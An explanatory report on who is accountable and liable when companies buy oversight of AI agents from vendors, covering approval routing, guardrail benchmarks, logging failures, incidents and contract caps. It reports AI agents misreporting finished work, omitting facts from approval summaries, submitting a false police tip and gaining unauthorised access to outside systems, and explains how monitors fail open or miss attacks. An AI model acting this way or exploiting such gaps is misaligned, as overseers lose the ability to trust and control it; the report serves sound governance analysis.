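# Who is accountable when oversight of AI agents is bought as a service

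## What does a company buy when it buys oversight of its AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also takes actions through other software, such as paying an invoice, deleting a file or sending an e-mail. Companies that run agents can now rent software from an outside supplier to control them. The software checks each action against the company's rules, blocks what the rules forbid, sends some actions to a person for approval, and keeps a record. If it fails and money goes to the wrong people, both the company that ran the agent and the supplier that helped oversee it are closely involved in the loss. Which of them owes an explanation, and which owes money, depends first on what the company bought from the supplier.

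### One action, from request to record

Agents are hard to supervise because nobody writes out their steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the system is running, and which may do the same task differently on different runs. A company therefore has to check an agent's actions as they come up, because inspecting its behaviour once before launch is not enough.

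The usual place to check an AI agent's actions is the tool call, the message by which the agent tells another program what to do. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle complaints and issue refunds, and requires a manager to approve any refund above $500. A customer complains about a broken oven, and the agent decides to refund $900. It produces a tool call that names the refund software, the order and the amount.

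In a supervised system, another program holds the call before it reaches the refund software and sends the details to a policy decision point (Shaw, 2026, *No Decision Without a Record*). This service compares the call with the organisation's written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval". A $900 refund requires approval, so the manager gets a message with a summary of the case. If the manager approves, the system releases the call and the customer gets the money; if the manager refuses, the system stops the call. Either way, the system logs the proposed action, the rule that applied, the decision and the name of whoever made it.

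The rules can be very short. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud-computing business, the policy is a single statement that permits the refund tool when the amount is under $1,000. In a test, it allows a $500 refund and blocks a $2,000 one. The customer writes the statement, or describes the limit in plain English for AWS's software to translate, so the protection depends heavily on the number the customer chooses. The policy applies only to calls that pass through AWS's gateway, the checkpoint to which the customer has attached it.

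A log entry is limited evidence of what an agent did. Shaw studied Oathpost, a product that writes each entry before it gives its answer, and used an example to explain that order. An agent refunds $450, then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The tamper check doesn't detect the loss because it confirms only that the surviving entries link up. Shaw then deliberately produced this failure by loosening the database's settings. Over five runs, the logs lost seven decisions but all still passed verification. Under the strict settings, the log kept every decision that the agent's side had received, but it also contained thousands that arrived too late for the agent's side to use. An entry therefore proves that the service reached a decision, but the payment company's records are needed to confirm that the money moved.

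### Three services, sometimes from three suppliers

Vendors sell three services, separately or together. *Approval routing* holds an agent's proposed action and sends it to a chosen person to approve or reject. *Enforcement* allows, changes or blocks an action according to a written policy. *Logging* records what the agent proposed, what was decided, who decided it, and what happened next.

HumanLayer began as approval routing and little else. Dex, in *HumanLayer*, the founder's launch notice, offered approvals over text message, e-mail and the workplace chat service Slack, for agents built with any language model. The customer's own code marks the actions that need approval and waits. The vendor's side, in HumanLayer's words, is "responsible for finding the right human and collecting their feedback". That is a real handover, since deciding whom to ask is a piece of management that a retailer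 would otherwise do itself. (The team has since turned to a tool for running coding agents, according to Ravi, another vendor in the field.)

The customer still has to judge when to ask for human approval. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this approval is only a step that a policy can call for. Somebody has to write the policy, decide what the reviewer will see, and keep the number of requests low enough for a person to read. If a retailer buys approval routing but sends every refund to one manager, requests will pile up without proper review.

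Enforcement can involve two firms. Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, lets an outside security company judge each tool call before it runs. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* and Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describe two such services. Microsoft's platform sends the security company the proposed call, along with the user's request and the recent conversation. The company replies "allow" or "block", and the platform enforces the decision. CrowdStrike, however, examines only the tool's name and inputs. In the case of the broken oven, it would analyse the refund tool and the $900, but not the conversation that led the agent to that figure.

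CrowdStrike also offers a setting that records activity without applying any rules. Two retailers could therefore hold the same subscription, but only the one that applies rules could use it to stop an agent's actions.

### When no answer comes

All of these arrangements need a rule for what happens when the oversight service doesn't respond. A system *fails open* if the action goes ahead anyway, and *fails closed* if the action stops. Failing closed means that a vendor's outage halts the customer's refunds, including the proper ones. Failing open means that refunds continue unchecked, possibly without the customer knowing.

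Suppliers often make failing open the default, so the agent carries on if the check doesn't reply in time. Copilot Studio gives the outside security company one second to reply. If no reply arrives, the default in Microsoft's preview documentation for customers is to let the agent carry on, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. The documentation is unclear about whether that choice always holds. According to a note in the same guide, the tool runs once the second is up, and Microsoft's instructions to security vendors also treat a late reply as "allow". CrowdStrike tells its customers that the outcome depends on the administrator's setting. A company with a lot of money depending on that check has good reason to test it. Oathpost also fails open by default, although its documentation recommends failing closed for every agent that is meant to obey the rules.

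AWS's software refuses any action that no rule permits, a principle that AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* calls "default deny". This safeguard covers gaps in the rules, but it doesn't specify what happens when the service that reads the rules is unreachable.

People also fail to respond, and for much longer periods. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes sample code that reminds an approver after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 and can wait seven days before the request expires. In the guide's sample for expired requests, the task stops, but the developer writes that code and could as easily let the task continue.

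### The parties, and three meanings of "responsible"

Several parties are involved in a single refund. The *model developer* trains the language model. The *agent builder*, which may be a software firm or the retailer's own staff, turns the model into an agent by adding tools and instructions. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes and buys the oversight, in this case the retailer. The *oversight vendor* sells approval routing, enforcement or logging for agents that it does not itself deploy. Vendors also rely on their own suppliers. Oathpost depends on a database, a temporary data store and a separate policy engine, and HumanLayer's requests reached people through Slack and the phone networks. The *approving person* is usually an employee of the deployer. The *people harmed* vary with the mistake. An overpayment may harm the deployer itself, while a leaked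 customer file or a cancelled order harms outsiders who have probably never heard of the vendor.

Calling one of these parties "responsible" can mean that it did the task, that it is accountable or that it is liable. Who did the task is a question of fact, such as whether the vendor's software checked the refund or the manager clicked "yes". Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. The three often fall on different people or companies. For example, a shift manager may have approved a refund that the head of operations has to explain to the board, while the company bears the cost, or the vendor does if the contract provides for it.

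Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, says that accountability for an autonomous agent's actions "remains with the organization" that runs it. This is sound enough advice for managers, since an outside vendor cannot explain why the retailer let an agent issue refunds. But it does not settle who is liable, because a contract can require the vendor to repay part of a loss that only the retailer has to explain.

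### Who sells oversight

Gartner calls much of this market "guardian agents". Gartner (2025) sorts them into reviewers, which check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use; monitors, which track actions so that people or other software can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions as they happen. Monitors correspond roughly to logging and protectors to enforcement. Gartner has no separate category for approval routing, perhaps because it argues that guardian agents are needed because people cannot keep up with AI agents.

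Gartner estimates that companies put less than 1% of their agent budgets into guardian agents in early 2026 and expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Most installations in February 2026 were prototypes or pilots, according to a Gartner guide quoted in an article that Orchid Security, a vendor, contributed to The Hacker News.

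Microsoft put Agent 365, its product for listing, governing and securing agents, on general sale in May 2026 at $15 per user per month. By mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026), customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it, and it could connect to agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. However, Gartner cautioned in October 2026 that Agent 365 can discover other firms' agents but applies richer controls to Microsoft's own and to those that developers have specially integrated (parts of Gartner's assessment are reproduced in Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant*). Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's survey of 46 vendor families and offers, makes the same point about the wider market, where a product may list AI systems across a whole company but be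 able to stop only some of them.

Several of these vendors, including Microsoft and AWS, also sell the agents they oversee. AWS's enforcement service belongs to the same product family as its tools for building agents. Google, Salesforce and UiPath, which appear in Frontier's survey, have their own agent platforms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks instead sell a check on agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, and HumanLayer's original service worked with anyone's agents. A customer that buys both agent and oversight from one supplier has a single firm to pursue when something goes wrong, and that firm cannot blame another company's agent. But the customer then depends on that firm to explain what happened, when the firm's own agent may be at fault. The passages of Gartner's guide quoted by The Hacker News favour a neutral layer of oversight above the platforms. Orchid Security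 has an obvious interest in repeating that advice, but a supplier that oversees its own agents does have a conflict of interest.

### A bad weekend for the retailer

The invented retailer pays an oversight vendor $60,000 a year to route refunds above $500 to a manager, enforce the manager's decision and keep the log. Over one weekend the agent wrongly issues 1,400 refunds, all between $500 and $5,000, with an average of $900. The loss is $1.26 million, or 21 years of the vendor's fees.

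Five things could have gone wrong:

- **(a)** The retailer typed the approval threshold as $5,000 when it meant $500.
- **(b)** A vendor update made unanswered requests count as approved.
- **(c)** The manager approved everything, working from summaries that left out a key fact.
- **(d)** The agent used a payment connection that the retailer had never linked to the service.
- **(e)** The weekend's log is missing, so nobody can tell which of these happened.

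A missing log cannot itself cause wrongful refunds, so in (e) one of the other four must also have occurred. With a complete log, the retailer could tell them apart fairly quickly. If the threshold was mistyped, the log would show 1,400 refunds that the service allowed without asking anyone. If the update was faulty, it would show 1,400 approvals with no approver's name. If the manager approved everything, the same name would appear 1,400 times, about once every two minutes for 48 hours, which would be a reason to examine how the retailer staffed the job. If the connection was unlinked, the log would include the small refunds that took the proper route but none of the wrongful ones. Without the log, the retailer and the vendor can each blame the other, and the retailer's bank statement is consistent with both accounts.

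## How does bought oversight fail, and who could have prevented it?

The retailer's bad weekend had four possible causes, and different parties were responsible for them. Only the retailer knew that it meant $500 when it typed $5,000, and only the vendor knew what its update would do to unanswered requests. Responsibility for the other two causes is harder to assign, because the party that can see a problem developing cannot always fix it. For instance, a vendor can see hundreds of requests pile up on one manager, but it cannot hire a second manager.

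The table sorts the common failures by who could have foreseen them and who could have changed the outcome. It applies to arrangements like the retailer's, where the deployer writes the rules and names the approvers while the vendor runs the software.

| Service | Failure | Who could see it coming | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Request reaches the wrong person | Deployer | Deployer, or the vendor if it picks the approver |
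| Approval | Silence counts as consent | Vendor; deployer if it tests | Vendor; deployer if the product offers a choice |
| Approval | Too many requests | Both | Deployer |
| Approval | Misleading summary | Whoever designed the summary | Agent builder or vendor |
| Enforcement | Wrong policy | Deployer | Deployer |
| Enforcement | Harmful action missed | Vendor; deployer if it tests | Vendor |
| Enforcement | Action outside the service's reach | Deployer | Deployer |
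| Logging | Records lost | Vendor | Vendor |
| Logging | Records incomplete | Both | Both |
| Logging | Records altered | Whoever controls access to the log | The same party |
| All three | Outage | Vendor | Vendor; deployer for what the agent does meanwhile |
| All three | Break-in at the vendor | Vendor | Vendor; deployer can limit the damage |

### When a person has to approve

Sending an approval request to the wrong person is usually the deployer's mistake, since only the deployer knows who understands refunds and who is on holiday. It is the vendor's mistake if the vendor promised to find the approver, as HumanLayer did.

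Unanswered requests are easier to plan for. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for customers who build agents, recommends a safe default, typically blocking the action, when nobody answers a request in time. A deployer can check this before launch by sending a test request and ignoring it. But a later update could reverse the default, and only the vendor would know in advance.

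Reviewer overload builds up more gradually. AWS warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", which is plausible, though its guide gives no figures for how quickly reviewers tire or how much they then miss. AWS recommends letting the agent read data freely, asking one reviewer about minor changes, and keeping stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The deployer has to set those tiers and provide the reviewers, but the vendor may hold the approval timestamps. If a manager takes three seconds over each refund, the vendor could see that in the log well before the retailer sees the effect in its accounts, and a vendor that says nothing has ignored a warning it was well placed to notice.

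Some systems reduce reviewers' workload by letting them approve a type of action once for all future cases. AWS accepts this for routine work if the approval covers a specific command or resource and somebody can revoke it. An approval for all future refunds of any size would remove the manager from the process. The deployer would have granted that approval, but the vendor's product would have allowed it.

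Even a careful reviewer depends on the agent's summary. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article by the analyst firm Forrester, gives the example of an agent that asks a procurement manager to approve a supplier. The agent mentions the low price, fast delivery and existing relationship, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves. The request reached the right person, who answered in time, and the log shows a valid approval.

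Whoever decided what appears on the manager's screen could have prevented this. If the agent writes its own summary, that is the agent builder. If the vendor's software composes the message, the vendor could add facts from the company's records, if the deployer gives it access. AWS asks that the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences be available beside the request, with the main points highlighted. In the retailer's case, the manager might have needed only one more line, such as the price the customer paid for the oven.

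### When software has to block

Even a policy with no typing errors can be wrong. A limit of $1,000 on each payment does not limit the day's total, and permission to open a customer's record may not limit how many records the agent can open. Forrester uses both examples to show that a series of permitted actions can add up to something the company never meant to permit. The deployer knows what it meant to permit, and the vendor's part is to offer rules that can express it, for example by tying each payment to an invoice and allowing only one payment per invoice.

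*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed rules of this kind could enforce 74% of the specified policy requirements it examined, often by simple means. The remaining requirements call for judgement, such as whether a message is threatening or whether an action suits the user's request. Vendors sell *guardrails* for this purpose, which are filters that usually use a language model to classify a text or an action as safe or unsafe.

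A guardrail can miss something harmful or wrongly flag something harmless, and the rate of either error means little without the other. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of guardrail tests, found that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless items on its questions about the EU's AI Act, while Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged 27.1%. Microsoft's lower rate alone doesn't show that its guardrail is better, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 0%.

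Independent tests are valuable because vendors often publish their own. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guardrails, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on the same material in *BELLS-O*. The best specialised filter for harmful requests caught 94.9% of them with no false alarms. On prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% at its default settings but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The researchers had deliberately made those harmless prompts look like attacks, so ordinary customers would set off fewer false alarms. Still, a deployer that looked only at the detection rate would have bought a filter that struggles to tell an odd request from a dangerous one.

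*BELLS-O* tested text, not the actions of agents, and skill at judging one carries over only partly to the other. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a text filter from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter planted instructions while they work. Its false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10% respectively.

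Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 10,000 actions in a day, of which 20 are harmful. A filter that catches 54% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would stop about 11 of the harmful actions, miss nine, and also stop nearly 1,000 harmless ones. If a manager spends two minutes reviewing each stopped action, one day's false alarms would take 33 hours to clear. The backlog would then look like a result of the retailer's poor staffing, even though the vendor's weak filter caused it.

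Guardrails' success at catching agents' unsafe actions varies widely across products and tasks. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer as a person would. One caught 48% of the unsafe actions and another, called DeAction, caught 21%, although both used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a different set of tasks, DeAction did better than the other guardrail. A deployer therefore learns little from a vendor's general score until it tests the product on its own agents' work.

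Developers who test their own products report better numbers. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that its guardrail of the same name missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe ones. A list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88.4%. NeMo Guardrails, a rival tool, blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine programming steps. However, AgentTrust's developers wrote the instructions that adapted NeMo to the task, so the figure may reflect their set-up as much as the tool. They also left Llama Guard out of the standard comparison because they could not reach its hosting service from mainland China.

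Guardrails may have only a modest effect on what agents finally do. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested four models on 400 scenarios under each of four conditions, with and without guardrails. Guardrails raised the share of safe outcomes from 89.4% to 92.9%, eliminating about a third of the unsafe ones. They did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, though the agents finished only 34–38% of tasks in any condition. The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-5.3 acted unsafely in 16.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for the older GPT-5.2. A deployer that buys a good guardrail and then switches to a less safe model could end up worse off, and the vendor might not know about the switch.

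A guardrail also has to receive an action in order to check it. If the retailer never linked one of its payment connections to the guardrail, the vendor could not check payments made through that connection and usually had no way of knowing it existed. A deployer that buys its agent from another firm may not see much either. Forrester points out that such a buyer gets claims about how the agent behaves but cannot see the plans behind its actions. In that case, the agent builder may be the only party that could have seen the gap.

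### When the record has to survive

In September 2024, Microsoft lost customers' security logs, a rare case in which the facts are fairly clear. Business Insider obtained the notice to customers, which dated the fault to between 2 and 19 September, and Microsoft later confirmed the loss to Cybersecurity Dive. The affected products included Entra, which records sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks.

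The loss began when Microsoft, while fixing a bug in its log-collection service, exposed an unrelated bug in its internal monitoring software, according to Heimdal Security, a security vendor that summarised Microsoft's preliminary review. Some of that software stopped uploading records but kept storing them locally. According to CISO2CISO, new records overwrote old ones when the local storage filled up, so the old ones were permanently lost.

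Microsoft said the bug was unrelated to a security breach, but customers who were breached themselves in those weeks may have lost the evidence. Customers could not have foreseen or fixed the bug. At most, a customer that tracked how many records arrived each day might have noticed a drop and started keeping copies elsewhere. The missing records were security logs, not records of AI agents, but the retailer depends on its vendor in the same way.

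An intact record can still be wrong if it relies on what the agent reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents e-mail accounts, file storage and broad control of their own computers, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system showed otherwise. For example, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A log built from such messages would record a deletion that never happened. The vendor could avoid this by taking the outcome from the database or payment system instead, but only if the deployer connects those systems to the log.

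The agents in that experiment could also edit the files that held their own instructions and daily notes, so such notes are not a reliable audit log. An outside vendor can store the record where neither the agent nor the deployer's staff can change it, which is one of the better reasons to buy the service. This arrangement is less reassuring when the vendor's own software may be at fault, because the vendor then holds the evidence against itself.

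### When one fault reaches many customers

A vendor's mistake can affect thousands of companies on the same day, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024. Preventing an outage is the vendor's job, but the deployer can often choose whether its agents stop or keep running without oversight during one.

Break-ins are harder to prepare for. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program through which a company's software reaches many different language models. Like an approval service, it sits between a company's software and the outside world. On 24 March 2026, two versions of it containing malicious code appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code appeared to collect passwords and access keys and send them to an outside address. LiteLLM's developers believe the break-in came through Trivy, a security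 scanner they used to check their own releases.

FutureSearch (2026), an outside company, was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, says PyPI isolated them only after three hours. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours.

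Customers were safe if they used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official packaged version, or if they had set their systems to install a specific earlier version. Those at risk had let their systems fetch the newest release, or used another program that did so. LiteLLM was better placed to prevent the break-in, because it chose its scanner and controlled its publishing accounts. But a customer could have avoided the damage, without knowing anything about Trivy, by refusing to install updates it hadn't checked.

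### Would the deployer do better on its own?

Keeping oversight in-house does not remove these problems, even at a company with unusual expertise. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Anthropic wrote those instructions, so it was responsible for what the table calls a wrong policy.

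Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police had not known about it, according to the Associated Press report *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The website's control, not one of Anthropic's, had therefore kept the tip from reaching an investigator.

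The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal. Most came to light in a records review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other work. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of records reviewed. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a failure rate to compare with a vendor's.

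An earlier review shows how much effort a thorough search can take. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner built all four tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three incidents but missed the set of records that contained the fourth. A second search covered 481 million records and found no others as serious. Few retailers could run a search that large. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live check the company has also built for its tests, which blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

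The argument for a specialist vendor is that it can spread such work over many customers and learn from all of them. The evidence on expertise is mixed. Waibl and colleagues found that the two best specialised detectors caught 92–96% of attacks that planted instructions in text, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69%. They had asked the general models to look for harm rather than planted instructions, which may have widened the gap. The general models did better overall at detecting prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that four specialised filters raised fewer false alarms than general models did on average, but the filters' miss rates ranged from 11% to 50%, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "specialist" how much a filter will miss.

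These studies also don't compare vendors with deployers, since some of the best specialised filters are free to download and a deployer with a few engineers can run one itself. Nor do they test whether vendors benefit from seeing many customers, because each study scored tools on a fixed set of examples. It is still reasonable to think they do. FutureSearch's report about LiteLLM helped every other user of PyPI, and a vendor that finds a new attack at one customer can protect the rest within hours, although a bad update can reach all of them the same way.

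The main argument against the vendor is that it doesn't know the retailer's business. Attacks look similar across companies, but a refund that is normal at a furniture shop may be absurd at a bakery. The retailer knows its prices, staff and payment connections, and most of the useful rules follow from those. A vendor is probably better at recognising known attacks and at keeping records safe from the agent. It could not have known that the $5,000 threshold was a typing mistake, but it could have shown the retailer how many of last month's refunds would have gone through without approval at that threshold.

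## Who pays under the vendors' contracts?

A vendor that could have warned the retailer about the $5,000 threshold doesn't automatically owe the retailer money for failing to do so. Whether it does depends first on the contract, which usually starts from the vendor's standard terms. Several vendors publish these terms, which give a rough idea of what the retailer would get back.

### What one vendor promises

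HiddenLayer, an AI security company in Texas, sells AI Runtime Security, a product that inspects agents' tool calls and can raise an alert, remove sensitive data or block the call. Its terms, in HiddenLayer's *AI Discovery Product-Specific Terms* (2026), last updated on 15 June, make the customer responsible for setting and maintaining the rules. HiddenLayer accepts no liability for anything the product does, or fails to do, because of those settings. It does not guarantee that the product will detect every attack or breach of policy, and the product covers only systems the customer has connected to it.

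Under another clause, if HiddenLayer supplies the decision and a different company's gateway carries out the block, HiddenLayer is not liable for failures in the gateway. If HiddenLayer correctly returns "block" but the gateway lets the refund through, the retailer would have to pursue the gateway's supplier, whose own contract may also exclude the loss.

Most of these exclusions are reasonable individually, since they concern settings, connections and gateways that HiddenLayer doesn't control. The customer has to rely on what HiddenLayer does promise. In its *Master Terms* (2026), HiddenLayer promises that its products will "substantially conform" to their documentation and that its services will meet accepted industry practice. The terms define documentation as manuals and specifications, and expressly exclude marketing materials. A product that approves unanswered requests therefore breaches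 the contract if the manual states that they stay blocked, but the retailer has a much weaker case if only the sales brochure made that claim.

The same terms cap each side's total liability at the customer's fees for the 12 months before the claim, except for gross negligence (roughly, recklessness) or wilful misconduct. A separate sentence excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data, with no exception for gross negligence. A customer that proves gross negligence could therefore avoid the cap but still be unable to recover those losses.

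HiddenLayer can also suspend the service without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the terms. If the customer bought through a reseller and the reseller doesn't pay, HiddenLayer can suspend the service after giving notice, even if the customer has paid its bill. If the system fails open, a billing dispute between two other companies could then leave refunds unchecked.

### How other suppliers compare

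Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses but does not oversee them while they run. Even so, its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) has similar terms on most points that matter to the retailer.

| Term | HiddenLayer | Mindgard |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Stated exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Mindgard's own indemnity; liability that the law does not let it limit |
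| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Ownership of records | Customer owns its content | Mindgard owns the test results |
| Cap during a free trial | $100 | $500 |

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring. Both companies' indemnities cover claims that the software infringes a patent or copyright, but not a shopper's lawsuit against the retailer after the agent leaks the shopper's address. HiddenLayer's cap also appears to limit its indemnity, while Mindgard's does not. According to *AI Insurance Gap*, a commentary by the law firm Honigman, most AI vendors' agreements put indemnities under a cap of 12 months' fees.

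The terms on records are less generous than the table suggests. HiddenLayer counts data that its products generate for a customer as the customer's content, which seems to include a log of the agent's actions. But unless the parties agree otherwise, the customer must back up that content itself. If HiddenLayer loses the content, it only has to make reasonable efforts to restore it from a backup, if one exists. These are bad terms for a retailer that bought the service partly to have a reliable record. Mindgard's customers need its consent to show test results to outsiders, unless the law requires disclosure or the outsider is helping to fix the problem. A retailer would therefore need Mindgard's consent to use the results to show an insurer how carefully it had tested its agent.

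Larger suppliers make similar promises. CrowdStrike, which sells oversight of other firms' agents, bought Pangea, an AI detection and response company, in September 2025. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the annual report CrowdStrike filed in March 2026, the company typically promises that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and materially match its help documentation. It also generally indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims. For customers of Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's own staff run the software, it also covers certain costs of a security breach, subject to conditions. CrowdStrike has insured itself against those payments.

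Buying through a large platform doesn't necessarily make the platform liable. For sales in its marketplace, Microsoft offers a template contract between the customer and the software's publisher. Under the template, Microsoft is not a party and disclaims all liability. A retailer that bought oversight there on those terms would have a claim only against the vendor.

### How common are caps?

Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* took the figure from TermScout, which rates and certifies contracts. Mack compared "a sampling" of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software subscriptions, but did not say how many contracts there were. The article is undated, but *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (Mack, 2025) gave several of the same TermScout figures on 31 March 2025, so the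 data are probably at least that old. A byline has listed Mack as TermScout's chief executive, and the company has a commercial interest in drawing attention to one-sided contracts.

The claim has changed as others repeated it. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) repeated the 88% figure and added that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, which Mack had not said. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* turned this into a claim that 88% of vendors cap liability at a single month's fee. That would cap the retailer's damages at $5,000 instead of $60,000. According to TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*, most software subscriptions cap liability at 12 months' fees, as HiddenLayer's and Mindgard's terms do.

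AI vendors also look fairly ordinary on this point in the original comparison, since 81% of the other software contracts had caps. The gap in warranties was much wider, with only 17% of the AI contracts promising that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the others. HiddenLayer makes that promise, so the retailer would be better off under its terms than under most of the AI contracts in Mack's sample.

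Customers and vendors regularly negotiate the limits on a vendor's liability, according to Legal Evolution's *What Is Market for Limitation of Vendor Liability* (2022). Large companies may require customised terms, as Mack observes, while mid-sized buyers often accept the vendor's standard terms.

### What the retailer would recover

If the retailer's vendor used HiddenLayer's terms for its approval service, the retailer could recover at most $60,000 of the $1.26 million loss and would bear at least $1.2 million itself. If the retailer had subscribed only three months before the loss and paid monthly, the cap might be $15,000.

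Whether the retailer receives even that much depends on the cause:

- **A mistyped threshold** would bring nothing, because the customer is responsible for its own settings.
- **An update that approved unanswered requests** is the retailer's best case. If the documentation described such requests as blocked, the vendor broke its promise and could owe up to $60,000.
- **A manager misled by poor summaries** would probably bring nothing. HiddenLayer does not promise that its products' output will be accurate or complete, and it excludes liability for customers' reliance on AI-generated output. The retailer would need a specific promise in the documentation, such as a statement that every request shows the price paid.
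- **An unlinked payment connection** would bring nothing, because the service covers only connected systems.
- **A missing log** would not bring any payment by itself, and it could cost the retailer the claim over the update.

The log matters because the party that claims money generally has to prove the breach. The vendor's release records might show what the update did, but the retailer might have to sue to see them.

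The vendor could dispute even the loss from the faulty update. The retailer would argue that the unapproved refunds were a direct loss, because they were paid when the service failed to hold them. The vendor might reply that the agent's bad decisions caused the refunds, making them an indirect loss, and that the contract excludes all indirect losses. The retailer seems to have the better argument, since the whole purpose of the service was to stop those payments. But with only $60,000 at stake, its legal fees could exceed what it would win.

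### When courts set a cap aside

Courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but some contracts include exceptions, such as HiddenLayer's for gross negligence. Other exceptions come from the law and apply regardless of the contract. In England, for example, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to reject an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms. English law governs Mindgard's contracts with customers outside the United States, so a British customer might be able to rely on that Act.

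The retailer's situation resembles *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a case in New York's highest court about a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. The building's owner had hired Holmes Protection to monitor its fire alarm and pass any signal to the fire department. Holmes received signals, but its dispatcher did not pass them on, apparently after mistaking an earlier call from the building for a request to take the alarm out of service. In its defense, Holmes relied on contract terms that excluded or limited its liability.

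The court held that such terms could protect Holmes from claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. To defeat a limit agreed between two businesses, the conduct had to "smack" of intentional wrongdoing or show reckless indifference to other people's rights. The court left for trial whether the dispatcher had made a simple mistake or acted recklessly.

Like Holmes, an approval vendor receives a signal and must pass it to the right person. Under the *Sommer* test, a programming slip in an update would probably count as ordinary negligence, and the cap would apply. The retailer would have a stronger case if the vendor's staff had learned on Saturday morning that the service was approving unanswered requests and had left it running until Monday. Customers whose contracts make no exception for gross negligence face a further difficulty, because the New York rule covers terms that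 exclude liability or limit it to a nominal sum, and a vendor could argue that a full year's fees are not nominal.

Delta Air Lines is trying to avoid a cap in a far larger case. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though Gizmodo notes that it saved $50 million on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass, among other claims.

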